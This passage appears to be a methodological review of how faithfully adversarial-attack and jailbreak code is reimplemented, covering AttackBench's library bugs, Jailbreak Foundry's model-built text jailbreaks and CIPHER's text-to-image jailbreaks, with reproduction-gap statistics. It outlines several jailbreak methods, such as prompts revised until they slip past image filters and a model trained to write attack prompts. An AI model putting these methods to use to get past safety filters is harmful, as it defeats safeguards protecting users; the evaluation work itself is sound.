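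If each try instead runs five full starts, it uses 1,000 passes. Two tries, at sizes 10 and 5, use up the budget, so the search never reaches the smaller sizes. This is the worst case, since a program can skip the remaining starts once one succeeds.

The attack still finds an adversarial example, but with a much larger perturbation than necessary. This matches the results, in which ART's version succeeded on 98.8% of images when perturbations could be any size. Someone who checked only that success rate would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

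The number of restarts may not be the whole explanation. ART's version loses ground under the other norms too, but much less:

| Norm | Original APGD | ART's APGD | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 90.9% | 25.6% | −65.3 |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | 71.5% | −21.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 77.5% | −20.0 |

The 71.5% is the average of ART's scores on the five models. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's version scores 95.8% under ℓ2 and 12% under ℓ1. If the default of five restarts applies to both norms, something else must lower the ℓ1 score. The search starts at a different size for each norm, so running out of passes early may lower the score more under ℓ1.

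The algorithm itself may also contribute. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that established ℓ1 versions of PGD are weaker than they should be because they don't properly account for the valid range of colour values. The simplest ℓ1 step puts the whole change into a single colour value, and if that value is already near its maximum, most of the step has no effect. Croce and Hein designed an ℓ1 version of APGD to fix this. If ART applies the general 2020 method to ℓ1 without that correction, it would do badly under ℓ1 in particular. A simple test would be to rerun ART's version with one restart and see how much of the 65-point gap disappears.

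Five restarts is a reasonable choice for someone with plenty of computing power, so ART's code isn't wrong in the usual sense. Some benchmarks that test how well language models find mismatches between papers and code exclude differences in default settings, but here a default is the most likely cause of a very large gap.

### Different loss functions and coding errors

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's rewrite scored 95.9% and 97%. The paper's ranking table conflicts with the ℓ2 result, because it lists the two versions together with 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point to the default loss as the reason for the gap. The original uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct label. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which compares the correct label's raw score with the highest score among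 the wrong labels and adjusts for the overall scale of the scores.

AdvLib's version is therefore less faithful to the original defaults but stronger on these models. A reviewer checking fidelity should report the changed loss as a departure, while someone testing a defence may prefer to keep it. A large gap between two versions doesn't show which one follows the paper.

DLR isn't always better either. Pintor and colleagues attacked one defence with both losses and measured robust accuracy of 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. On another defence, cross-entropy gave 99% and DLR gave 0%. The ranking of two versions can therefore reverse from one model to another, which is a good reason to use several models.

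Cinà and colleagues also list five coding problems:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes if its starting images don't all fool the model.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if an image's label number equals the number of classes.
- Torchattacks' FAB attack crashes under ℓ1 because the code has no case for that norm.
- ART's JSMA attack can only aim for a particular wrong label, not for any wrong label.
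- Foolbox's FMN attack crashes under ℓ0 when it moves an image back into the permitted range.

Four of these are crashes and the other is a missing feature, so a user would probably notice them without a benchmark. The restart setting, the doubled backward passes and the batches with no gradient are more dangerous because they are silent.

### A flaw that four libraries shared

Comparing versions can reveal a fault only if at least one version doesn't have it. Three years before AttackBench, Pintor and colleagues found a fault shared by the PGD code of four widely used libraries. They call it F3 in their list of six ways an attack can fail.

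PGD changes the image at every step, and an image that fools the model at step 30 may no longer fool it at step 50. A sound attack returns the best image it found. With F3, the code returns the last image even when only an earlier one fooled the model, so the user counts the attack as failed. Pintor and colleagues found this in Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6.

To detect it, they saved every image along the attack's path and flagged each case where the returned image failed but an earlier one had succeeded. They applied this test to k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes the loss change abruptly between very similar images. The original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 67%. The test flagged 23% of the images, so counting the discarded successes would lower robust accuracy to about 44%. When the researchers also added more steps and averaged the gradients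 over nearby images, robust accuracy fell to 9%.

The test flagged nothing on an undefended model or on a model with a sound defence, and the four libraries would give correct results on such models despite the flaw. On a model like k-Winners-Take-All, all four could overstate robustness for the same reason, and a researcher who saw them agree would have no cause for suspicion. Agreement between libraries is weak evidence of correctness when they may have followed the same basic recipe or copied the same code. The same problem arises when human and model reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

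AttackBench can't reveal flaw F3, even if one library has fixed it and another hasn't, because its counting program keeps the best image from each run and so repairs the flaw automatically. This is fair for comparing how well attacks search, but a library's score in AttackBench may be better than what a user gets by calling the library directly.

### The 2025 follow-up and the state of the faults

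*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) mostly summarises the AttackBench results for people who must judge whether a robustness test is trustworthy. It mentions the EU's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and argues that a flawed attack could undermine a certification. It points readers to a public leaderboard and advises them to audit library code before relying on it. It also repeats the APGD comparison, but credits the 90.9% to AdvLib instead of the original code, while the 2024 results give that score for both versions.

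When someone adds an attack to the leaderboard, the software compares its perturbations with the stored ones, updates *a\** and recalculates all the scores without rerunning the old attacks. An old attack's score can therefore fall even though its code hasn't changed.

The follow-up reports no fix to ART's restart setting or to F3. Neither does the page for *AttackBenchLib*, a newer package by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues that makes the benchmark easier to install and run. That page lists the library versions of each attack that the package can run and marks two as not working yet. The faults may still be there, so it is safest to check the installed version.

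For F3, a user can save the intermediate images from a small run and count how often the code discards a successful one. The user should also set the restarts, loss and number of steps explicitly and report them. Torchattacks' documentation lists APGD's defaults as one restart, cross-entropy loss and 10 steps. APGD manages its steps better than plain PGD, but an attack with 10 steps made the ensemble defence look 48% robust when its true robust accuracy was 0%.

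Faulty implementations may have inflated results in published work, according to the AttackBench project site. Pintor and colleagues recommend that researchers re-evaluate defences originally tested with the flawed PGD code.

### What the comparison requires

The method requires a score that means the same thing for every version. Perturbation size works for image attacks because any program can calculate it, but text jailbreaks have no equivalent, since their success rate depends on the judge.

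It also needs at least two versions of the attack. AttackBenchLib lists the ALMA attack only in AdvLib. Under ℓ1, ALMA scores 97% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model but only 17% on the model that hides its gradients. The low score could come from a weakness in the published algorithm or a mistake in AdvLib's code. The other attacks in the benchmark found smaller perturbations, but their results can't explain why ALMA missed them. To find out, someone would have to compare AdvLib's code with the source paper or write a second version.

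## Jailbreak Foundry: model audits of 30 reimplemented text attacks

Text jailbreaks rarely allow the side-by-side comparison that AttackBench makes, so Fang and colleagues check each attack in Jailbreak Foundry differently. A language model audits the code against a written specification, and then they run the attack in a setup matched to its source paper to measure the reproduction gap.

### From paper to plan to code

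Jailbreak Foundry splits the work among three models. The planner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reads the source paper, including the appendices, and writes a plan that copies the attack's prompts word for word and lists its steps, formulas, default settings, retry limits and stopping conditions. If the paper links to a reference repository, the planner downloads it, uses it to fill gaps, and records any conflicts with the paper.

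The coder, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns the plan into a module for a shared framework. It may read the repository, but it is instructed not to read the paper.

Two of the coder's rules guard against silent errors. Retry and restart limits must appear as named settings inside the attack, because they are part of the method. The coder also must not write code that fills in a default value when a call to a language model fails. For example, if a call to a model that scores candidate prompts failed and the program assigned a score of 0.5, the attack would still produce normal-looking results. Under this rule, the error stops work on that request, and the framework leaves the request out of the ASR.

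Leaving requests out also affects the score. If 5 of 50 requests fail for technical reasons and 36 of the other 45 succeed, the ASR is 80%. Counting the technical failures as unsuccessful attacks, as a source paper might, would give 72%.

Before the audit, the coder runs a short test script until it works on at least one request.

### How the auditor decides

The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, compares the code with the plan without running it. It records which lines of code implement each component of the plan and whether they match. It accepts only code that it scores at 100% for fidelity. A single missing or altered element, such as a wrong setting, blocks acceptance, as does an undocumented addition that changes the attack's behaviour.

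Code that does the same thing in a different way can still pass if the auditor justifies this in writing.

When the auditor rejects the code, the coder revises it and the auditor reads it again. The auditor must then check every earlier complaint, re-examine a random 20–30% of the components that passed before, and look for new problems. It is also instructed not to trust its previous verdict. The random re-examination alone has at most a 30% chance of catching a revision that breaks a previously correct component, but the auditor must also look harder at code that changed.

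If the code hasn't passed by the last round allowed, the system accepts its best candidate, as Fang and colleagues explain in their conference slides. The limit was probably five rounds, since no attack took more than five and 11 took exactly five. Some of those 11 may have run out of rounds instead of passing, but the results table doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Which source the auditor follows

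The auditor treats the plan as the highest authority, followed by the framework's interface rules and then the reference repository. It may not invent requirements. Under its instructions, the auditor should not report a problem if the code matches the plan and the framework but differs from a detail in the paper. A score of 100% therefore means that the code matches the plan, and a mistake by the planner can pass through the coder and auditor uncorrected.

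The instructions also contradict themselves. One passage tells the auditor to compare the code with both the paper and the repository. Another tells it not to read the paper, but the closing checklist asks it to confirm that it has read the paper completely. The auditor may have resolved this differently from run to run.

A later repair step, which applies only to attacks with a low ASR, reverses part of the ranking by giving the repository precedence over the paper when they conflict. If the two give different values for a setting, the finished code could use either, depending on whether the first version of the attack scored badly.

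### The paper-matched results

Fang and colleagues picked one published result per attack, usually the one for the most recent GPT model in the attack paper's main results table. All 30 results use AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two widely used lists of harmful requests.

Three of the source papers used human judges, which the paper-matched runs replaced with GPT-4o. A new judge can shift the ASR even if the attack code is perfect, especially when the attack makes many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes. If it scores 50 responses per request, it will count about 39.5% of requests as successes even when every response is a failure.

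The planner had official code for 22 of the 30 attacks and only the paper's text for the other 8. The mean signed gap was +0.26 points. Individual gaps ranged from −16 for ISA to +20 for SATA-MLM, an attack that hides a key word and has the model infer it. The mean absolute gap, which Fang and colleagues don't emphasise, was 5.7 points, calculated from the gaps they list.

Three of the listed gaps don't equal the difference between the two rates beside them. QueryAttack rose from 82.2% to 84.0%, which is +1.8 points, not +1.2. RTS-Attack fell from 96.2% to 92.0%, which is −4.2, not −2.2. TrojFill fell from 97.0% to 87.5%, which is −9.5, not −6.3. All three errors make the reproduction look closer than it was. The rates are probably right and the listed gaps wrong, because the published average of +0.26 matches the recalculated gaps, while the listed ones average +0.41. The rest of this section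 uses the recalculated gaps, which have a mean absolute value of 5.9 points.

### Why an average of +0.26 says little

Fourteen attacks scored above the published rate, 14 scored below it and two matched it exactly. The gaps cancel almost perfectly, and they do so across groups of attacks that behaved quite differently:

| Group | Attacks | Mean signed gap | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | +0.3 | 5.9 |
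| Official code available | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Paper text only | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| Published ASR below 80% | 9 | +5.7 | 9.5 |
| Published ASR of 90% or more | 15 | −3.2 | 4.3 |

Attacks rebuilt from text alone tended to be too weak, while those with official code were slightly too strong. Combining the two groups hides both tendencies.

The published rate matters even more. Half of the attacks had a published ASR of at least 90%, so their reimplementations could overshoot it by at most 10 points, and an error that made one of them stronger would barely show. Of the nine attacks with a published ASR below 80%, four came out more than 10 points above their published rate. Chance probably explains some of this pattern, because unusually high published rates tend to fall in a repeat run and unusually low ones tend to rise.

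Chance also explains much of the typical gap. Of the 30 reproduced rates, 17 are even whole numbers, which suggests that many of the runs used 50 requests. With 50 requests and a true ASR of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so a faithful rewrite would miss an exact published rate by about 4.5 points on average. The actual average gap, 5.9 points, is only slightly larger. But the same noise could hide a mistake that lowered the ASR by 5 points. SATA-MLM's 20-point gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

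In the plain-language summary for their conference paper, Fang and colleagues describe the system as "usually matching" the published rates. Under Inspect Evals' five-point tolerance, 18 of the 30 reimplementations would pass and 12 would need investigation.

### A repair step for weak attacks only

Jailbreak Foundry investigates only shortfalls of more than 10 points. Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent that can work for longer than the main coder, first lists differences between the new code and the reference code that might explain the low score. It then edits the attack and, if necessary, the test script, before another paper-matched run.

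Six attacks went through this repair, and Fang and colleagues report that their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. All of them improved except ISA, whose core logic already matched the reference repository.

Attacks that scored too high got no such review, however large the gap. Four ended more than 10 points above the published rate:

- SATA-MLM: +20.0
- SATA-ELP: +16.4
- JailExpert: +14.0
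- ReNeLLM: +13.5

Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's higher ASR to "stronger retries" and a more consistent focus on the main hidden word, which led to fewer invalid or refused answers. These are changes to the attack, and the auditor is supposed to reject undocumented additions that change behaviour, yet it passed this code in the second round. The plan may already have contained the changes, in which case the auditor had no reason to reject them. Either way, the reimplementation is a stronger attack than the one that scored 68% in the source paper, and a user who treats it as a copy will overestimate the original.

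The rule for keeping a repair has the same bias. The system keeps the repaired version if its ASR is at least as high as before, whether or not it is closer to the published rate. For example, if the published rate is 50% and a repair raises the ASR from 39% to 75%, the system keeps the repair, even though the result is now 25 points off instead of 11. Even when a repair changes nothing important, keeping the higher of two noisy scores raises the average.

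This bias helped produce the headline mean signed gap of +0.26 points. If the six repaired attacks had kept their original average gap of −16.2 points, the mean for all 30 would have been about −1.8. A fairer rule would be to review any attack with a gap of more than 10 points in either direction and keep whichever version follows the source more closely.

### What official code adds

To measure how much a reference repository helps, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from each paper's text alone and compared them with versions built from the paper and the official code. The mean attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The page for their software package describes this difference as a 19.8-point improvement in fidelity.

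A higher ASR isn't necessarily a more faithful one, though. The published rates for the same five attacks averaged 77.0%, so the text-only versions were 10.5 points too low on average and the versions with code were 9.3 points too high. The individual attacks make the problem clearer. The text-only column here comes from subtracting each attack's reported gain from its final ASR:

| Attack | Published | Paper text only | With official code |
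|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

(These columns average 66.3% and 87.1%, so they differ slightly from the reported means.)

For four of the five attacks, the version built with official code landed further from the published rate than the version built without it. Their average distance from that rate was 6.3 points without the code and 12.6 with it. The fifth attack, GTA, got much closer to its published rate with the code than without it. GTA is a complicated multi-turn attack, and its paper evidently left out something needed to implement it.

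This doesn't mean a repository makes a rewrite less faithful. According to Fang and colleagues, the repositories mostly supplied small details that the papers left open, such as default settings, longer role descriptions and strict output formats. A version written from the paper alone could lack those details and still come close to the published rate by luck or because another error offset the loss. The official code could also have improved after publication, or the new judge could be more lenient.

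Running the official code with the same victim model and judge would distinguish between these explanations. If it also scores 88% on SATA-MLM, the published 68% is out of date or came from different conditions. If it scores 68%, the rewrite has changed the attack. The agents read the repositories but didn't run the code.

Fang and colleagues picked the five attacks partly because they had the largest gains in the main results, so the average benefit across all 22 attacks with official code may be smaller.

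### Replacing or removing the planner and auditor

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tested how much each model contributes. For three attacks, they replaced the planner, coder and auditor one at a time with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. They also tried removing either the planner or the auditor. Testing these five changes on each attack took 15 runs.

| Version | GTA | ReNeLLM | PUZZLED |
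|---|---|---|---|
| Published ASR | 100.0% | 58.9% | 86.7% |
| Full system | 100.0% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Kimi as planner | 46.0% | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| No planner | 94.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi as auditor | 98.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| No auditor | 98.0% | 56.0% | 74.0% |

The planner mattered most. GTA's ASR fell by 54 points, to 46%, with Kimi as the planner, but by only 6 points with no planner. This makes sense because the other two models are instructed to follow the plan, so a bad plan can do more harm than none. The auditor was still running in the Kimi run, but its checks didn't prevent the drop. PUZZLED, a simpler attack, did slightly better with Kimi's plan.

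Replacing the coder changed the attack success rate by between −8.4 and +4.8 points. Removing the auditor lowered it by 2.0 points on GTA, 16.4 on ReNeLLM and 5.2 on PUZZLED. Fang and colleagues conclude that both the planner and the auditor are useful.

The evidence for the auditor is weaker than it looks. The drops of 2 and 5 points come from single runs and could easily be chance. On ReNeLLM, where the drop was large, removing the auditor brought the attack closer to the published rate, from 13.5 points above it to 2.9 points below. Removing the planner brought it closest, to 0.9 points below. So the experiment shows that the full system builds stronger attacks, but it can't show that the audits make them more faithful. Testing that would require planting known errors in the code and counting how many the auditor finds.

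There is one hint that auditing may help. The 11 attacks that went through five rounds finished an average of 3.9 points from their published rates, compared with 7.1 points for the 19 that went through fewer. With so few attacks, this difference could be due to chance, or the two groups could differ in other ways. Fang and colleagues instead tested the relationship between the number of rounds and the average ASR across ten victim models, and found no significant correlation (r = 0.186, p = 0.325).

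### A manual audit of four attacks

A rewrite can have a matching ASR without being faithful, so Fang and colleagues also compared four rewrites with their reference repositories by hand. They scored each on eight criteria: core steps, control flow, search limits, prompts, settings, candidate selection, stored information, and unsupported additions. A faithful component earns 2 points, a minor discrepancy 1, and a mismatch 0.

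| Attack | Reproduction gap | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | +0.4 | 16/16 | Pass |
| TrojFill | −9.5 | 15/16 | Pass |
| ReNeLLM | +13.5 | 13/16 | Pass |
| ABJ | +4.9 | 12/16 | Pass |

The scoring is generous in giving an attack the full 2 points for any criterion that doesn't apply, but this makes little difference here. Removing the inapplicable criterion would lower ABJ's score only from 75% to 71%. The pass rule is looser, because it ignores the total and requires only that none of the first seven criteria scores 0 and that no unsupported addition changes the attack's behaviour. A rewrite with minor discrepancies on all eight criteria would score 8 out of 16 and pass.

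ReNeLLM is the most informative case. The original code picks a new temperature for each call to the model that rewrites the request, while the new code always uses 0.5. The new code also stores slightly different information and includes extra fallback rules that can never run. Fang and colleagues consider these differences minor, and they may be right, but the audit doesn't identify what made the attack 13.5 points stronger. The fixed temperature is a plausible cause, and it would be easy to test by restoring the original behaviour and rerunning the attack.

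The automated auditor had accepted ReNeLLM on its first reading, but a comparison with the original code found the fixed temperature. The auditor's rules block acceptance when a setting doesn't match the plan, so either the auditor missed the fixed temperature or the plan already contained it.

The ABJ reimplementation lost points for changes that would matter only to some users. Its rule for deciding when an attempt has succeeded matches the original under the default settings but differs if the user requests several samples at a time. This difference wouldn't show up in the paper-matched run, which uses the defaults. The reimplementation also replaces the original helper model, whose provider was no longer available, with GPT-4o mini.

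Fang and colleagues chose the four attacks to cover different search methods and a wide range of gaps, but they didn't manually audit the attacks with the largest gaps: SATA-MLM (+20.0), ISA (−16.0) and SCP (−11.8). All four audited attacks have official code, so the audit provides no evidence about the eight that the system built from text alone.

The sample is also small: only four rewrites, all of which passed. If a fifth of all the rewrites had a serious fault, a random choice of four would contain no faulty ones 41% of the time. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of faulty rewrites would be about half.

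### Comparing intermediate outputs

For two other attacks, Fang and colleagues looked at what the code produces before the final score. One was Past Tense, the rewording attack whose original and new versions had the same outcomes on three requests. In one case the original needed one rewording and the new version needed three, but random variation in the wording could easily cause that difference.

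The other was QueryAttack, which turns a request into something like a database query. All 50 of the prompts the researchers examined had the intended structure. In the paper, they write that they "ran the original implementation" and then analysed 50 generated prompts, which suggests that the prompts came from the original code, but Fang and colleagues' slides present the same 50 as evidence about the new modules. If the prompts came from the original code, they confirm how the original attack works, and only the side-by-side examples in the paper test the rewrite.

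Even 50 correct prompts from the new code would show only that it builds requests in the right format, not that it stops at the right time or scores the answers correctly. The slides describe these comparisons as targeted checks, "not an exhaustive trace proof for all 30 modules".

A fuller version would be practical for many of the attacks. For an attack that builds one prompt and sends it once, a researcher could give both programs the same 50 requests and compare every prompt without querying the victim model. If a helper model writes the prompt, the researcher could save its answers from the original run and feed them to the new code, so any remaining difference must come from the code. For attacks that adapt to the victim's replies, the researcher would need to save and reuse those replies too.

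### What the model audits cost

An audit round took 3.2 minutes on average. Each attack needed about three rounds, so auditing took roughly 10 minutes per attack, or about five hours for all 30. Planning took about 4 minutes, and coding, including test runs, took around 20. Building an attack from start to finish took 28.2 minutes on average, ranging from 3 to 96. These times don't include the paper-matched runs.

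Fang and colleagues also counted tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that providers charge for. On a sample of 12 attacks, the system used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack:

| Stage | All tokens | Tokens not cached |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.40 million | 0.12 million |
| Coder | 2.65 million | 0.21 million |
| Auditor | 0.81 million | 0.24 million |

The auditor used about 21% of all tokens. Most of the tokens were cached, meaning the provider had already processed the same text and could reuse the work, usually at a much lower price. The auditor used about two fifths of the uncached tokens, more than either of the other models, so its share of the bill is probably higher than 21%. The exact share depends on each provider's prices.

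This is still quick compared with careful human review, which took up to an hour for a single long scoring script in the test by Hicsonmez and colleagues. The length of the paper-matched run is harder to predict because the number of attempts varies so much between attacks. With 50 requests, up to 20 attempts per request and five seconds per attempt, the run would take at most about 83 minutes if the attempts run one after another. An attack that makes one attempt per request would take about four minutes.

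Audits cost little, so it is practical to repeat one with a different model or with instructions to compare the code directly with the paper. Fang and colleagues used one auditor with one plan, so an independent second reading would be a natural addition. *CIPHER* (2026) covers attacks on image generators, where each attempt also requires generating an image, and this changes how much to rely on reading the code versus running it.

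## CIPHER: attacks on image generators and the cost of checking them

CIPHER uses language models to rebuild published jailbreaks of text-to-image models. Like Jailbreak Foundry, it splits the work between a planner, a coder and an auditor. It also has to rebuild the software that generates, filters and judges the images, and any of these parts can change the attack success rate (ASR) even when the attack code is perfect. *CIPHER* reports results for 11 published attacks.

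### What an image generator adds to the comparison

Most of these attacks target versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. To copy a published run, a reimplementation has to match at least five things besides the attack itself:

- the sampler, which is the procedure for removing the noise, and its number of steps
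- the random seed, which determines the starting noise
- the negative prompt, a list of things the generator should avoid
- the safety filter, which blocks suspicious prompts or finished pictures
- the image judge, which decides whether a picture counts as a success

A mistake in any of them, such as the seed, usually raises no error. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) introduced JailFuzzer, an attack in which language models keep revising a blocked prompt until a version gets through. JailFuzzer found a working prompt for every request against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter, but only 50.45% of those prompts still worked with a random seed. A reimplementation that searches with one seed and scores with another would report about half the published rate.

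It is easy to leave out an image generator's filter when reimplementing an attack. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran their attack, ICER, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without the built-in filter. ICER succeeded on 73.2% of requests with the filter and 84% without it, so a reimplementation without the filter would make the attack look about 11 points stronger. Some generators also return a blank picture when they block a request, and code that counts any returned picture as a bypass would score those blocks as successes.

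The rule for judging success can matter even more. ICER counts an attack as successful only if the new image scores at least 0.7 for similarity to the image the original prompt produced. Against SLD-MAX, a version of Stable Diffusion that steers strongly away from unsafe content, ICER's ASR was 67% with a threshold of 0.6, 58% with 0.7 and 18% with 0.8.

Long prompts can also make a reimplementation differ from the original test. Stable Diffusion normally uses only the first 77 tokens of a prompt, so if a rewrite uses newer software that processes the whole prompt, the generator receives different input.

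### Separate audits for the attack and the evaluation

CIPHER builds the attack, then the evaluation, and each stage has its own planner, coder and auditor. The attack auditor checks the order of steps, prompt templates, default settings, query limits and stopping rules. The evaluation auditor checks the victim model's settings, the filters, the judge's prompts and the calculation of the final score.

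Auditing the attack and the judge separately is useful because a weak attack and a lenient judge can cancel each other out in the final score. Each auditor checks for one of these faults directly.

As in Jailbreak Foundry, a mistake in the plan, such as the wrong version of a safety filter, can still pass the audit. In the formal definition of the system, the evaluation auditor receives the code, the evaluation plan and the framework's interface rules, but not the reference repository. According to the accompanying description, the auditor also checks against the source paper, but the formal definition doesn't include the paper.

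An audit also has a limited number of rounds, so code can leave the loop without passing. *CIPHER* reports a "95.1% autonomous verification pass rate" across the 11 attacks, with no manual code rewrites. That figure must be a share of smaller checks, some of which failed, because passing 10 of 11 attacks would give 90.9% and passing all 11 would give 100%.

### What the repair step may change

After the audits, CIPHER makes a paper-matched run. If the result differs from the published rate by more than a set tolerance, another model reads the logs and looks for the cause. That model may fix only engineering defects, such as timeouts that silently drop requests, images decoded in the wrong format, or a filter threshold that changed between software versions. It may not alter the attack's algorithm or tune the attack's settings to get closer to the published rate.

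These rules avoid the bias in Jailbreak Foundry, which repaired only attacks with low scores. CIPHER also judges repairs more fairly, running each repaired version and keeping it if the absolute gap is no larger than before.

The test still has two weaknesses. One is that keeping the closer of two noisy results makes the gap look smaller even if the repair did nothing. Suppose a rewrite is perfect and its score has a standard error of 5 points. Its average absolute gap is 4.0 points after one run and 2.3 if the system always runs it twice and keeps the closer result. The actual reduction is smaller because the system does a second run only when the first gap is large.

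The system can also throw away a correct repair. Suppose the published rate is 60%, a lenient judge adds 18 points and a decoding fault removes 8, so the first run scores 70%. Fixing the decoding fault raises the score to 78%. The gap from the published rate has grown from 10 points to 18, so the system undoes the fix.

### Results on 11 attacks

The mean absolute gap was 3.3 percentage points, and the median was 1.7. The mean was 1.4 points for the seven attacks with public code and 6.6 points for the four built from the paper's text alone.

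*CIPHER* subtracts the reproduced rate from the published one, so a positive number in the paper means the rewrite was too weak. The table reverses the signs to match the definition of the reproduction gap. The table's figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which called the system PixJail.

| Attack | Public code | Published | Reproduced | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
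| JailFuzzer | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| JPA | Yes | 90.9% | 91.1% | +0.2 |
| DiffZOO | Yes | 59.0% | 59.6% | +0.6 |
| DACA | Yes | 30.0% | 28.3% | −1.7 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Yes | 93.7% | 90.5% | −3.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | Yes | 54.2% | 50.0% | −4.2 |
| Low-Effort | No | 71.5% | 71.8% | +0.3 |
| PGJ | No | 100.0% | 92.8% | −7.2 |
| HTS | No | 81.5% | 89.4% | +7.9 |
| R2A | No | 90.0% | 73.9% | −16.1 |

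The earlier version gave an average error of 2.1% and a median of 0%, but these figures are signed, so the overshoot on HTS cancels the shortfall on PGJ. The absolute gaps in the table have a mean of 3.8 points and a median of 1.7. The current version improves on this by reporting absolute gaps. Its mean for the four attacks without code is lower than the 7.9 points in the table, so at least one of those four results must have changed between versions.

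Excluding the two attacks at 100%, the other five with public code differ from their published rates by a mean absolute gap of 2.0 points. If each run used about 200 requests, chance alone would make a perfect copy differ from an exact published rate by about 2.2 points on average, so these results are as close as can be expected.

The difference between attacks with and without code is less certain. It is based on four attacks, and R2A accounts for half of their total gap. In Jailbreak Foundry, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

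### Two matches at 100%

The two perfect matches are the least informative results in the table. For both *SneakyPrompt* (2023) and JailFuzzer, the published number is a bypass rate, the share of requests for which some prompt gets past the filter and produces a picture similar enough to the original request. Both attacks keep trying after a failure, which pushes the rate towards 100%.

JailFuzzer allows 4 queries in its first round and 10 in each of five more, or 54 in total, and needed 7.04 on average. As a rough model, suppose that each query has a 14.2% chance of success, which gives that average. Now suppose that a fault in the rewrite halves this chance to 7.1%. The bypass rate after 54 queries is

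1 − (1 − 0.071)⁵⁴ = 98.1%

That is about four failures in 200 requests. But the average number of queries nearly doubles, to about 14, so anyone who compares query counts will easily see the fault.

Both source papers report query counts and how often successful prompts work again. JailFuzzer's reuse rate of 50.45% with random seeds is a particularly good target because a rewrite can score above or below it. A reviewer would have good reason to check these other numbers, since the rebuilt JailFuzzer has 1,309 fewer lines of code than the original and the rebuilt SneakyPrompt has 1,075 fewer. CIPHER's shared software probably replaces many of those lines, but a bypass rate of 100% isn't enough to confirm that it replaces all of them correctly.

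The same two attacks' scores were very different from those above in CIPHER's standard benchmark, which allows one attempt per request and uses GPT-4o to judge the pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SneakyPrompt scored 53.0% and JailFuzzer scored 50.3%.

### An attack without its trained model

R2A, the attack from *Reason2Attack* (2025), depends on a language model trained to write attack prompts. The training used 400 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded prompts that got past the filters. The trained weights were never released, so a faithful reimplementation has to repeat the training.

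CIPHER describes R2A as a template-based attack that took 6–7 minutes to build. The original reinforcement learning used 2,490 prompts with eight candidates each, or 19,920 candidates in a single pass. Testing them at one image per second would take about five and a half hours. The rebuilt version therefore probably uses a model with suitable instructions but without the reinforcement learning.

The test conditions don't match either. The published 90% comes from 400 prompts that R2A's inventors collected. The attack could make up to six queries per prompt, with four pictures per query, and it succeeded if any harmful picture passed the filters. CIPHER's table lists the result as coming from a single attempt per prompt on I2P, a different set of prompts.

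The ablation tests in *Reason2Attack* show how much these differences could matter. With six queries, the untrained model succeeded on 49% of prompts and the trained one on 90%. With one query, the trained model succeeded on about 60%. If CIPHER allowed only one attempt, 60% is a better target than 90%, and the rebuilt attack is about 14 points too strong instead of 16 too weak. Neither number is clearly a reproduction gap, because the attack, the prompts and the number of attempts may all differ.

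### The ICER test

CIPHER stores attack code that has passed its audit and reuses parts of it for later papers. To test whether this memory helps, the researchers rebuilt ICER, which was not among the 11 attacks, four times, each time with more stored work. The ASR rose from 45.3% to 57.0%, which *CIPHER* presents as an improvement.

A higher rate is an improvement only if it is closer to the published rate. Chin and colleagues report two rates for ICER against SLD-MAX, 57.37% for requests involving nudity and 44.91% for violence, and *CIPHER* doesn't specify which requests it used. If it ran the nudity requests against that model, the last version almost matches the source paper and the first is 12 points too low. If it ran the violence requests, the first version almost matches and the last is 12 points too high, so the memory made the reproduction worse.

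It also doesn't report whether all four versions passed the audit. If they did, the audit accepted programs for the same attack whose rates differ by 11.7 points, so at least one is about 6 points or more from the correct rate. If some versions failed, the increase may only come from replacing failed code with accepted code. Either way, a passed audit doesn't justify skipping the paper-matched run.

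The number of candidate prompts ICER generates at a time, normally five, could explain the whole difference. In tests by Chin and colleagues, the ASR against SLD-MAX was 27% with one candidate and 57% with five. The number of passes through the requests also matters, since five candidates with a single pass gave only 38%. A reviewer comparing the four versions should check these two limits first.

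*CIPHER* also reports that, across three families of attacks, the memory improved code quality by up to 11.5% and reduced the number of audit rounds for two methods. The 11.5% matches a test on JailFuzzer in the earlier version of the paper, where GPT-5.5 rated the code for fidelity, correctness and reproducibility. It gave 8.16 out of 10 to the code built without memory and 9.10 to the code built with it. These ratings are a model's opinion of the code, so they can't replace a comparison with the published result.

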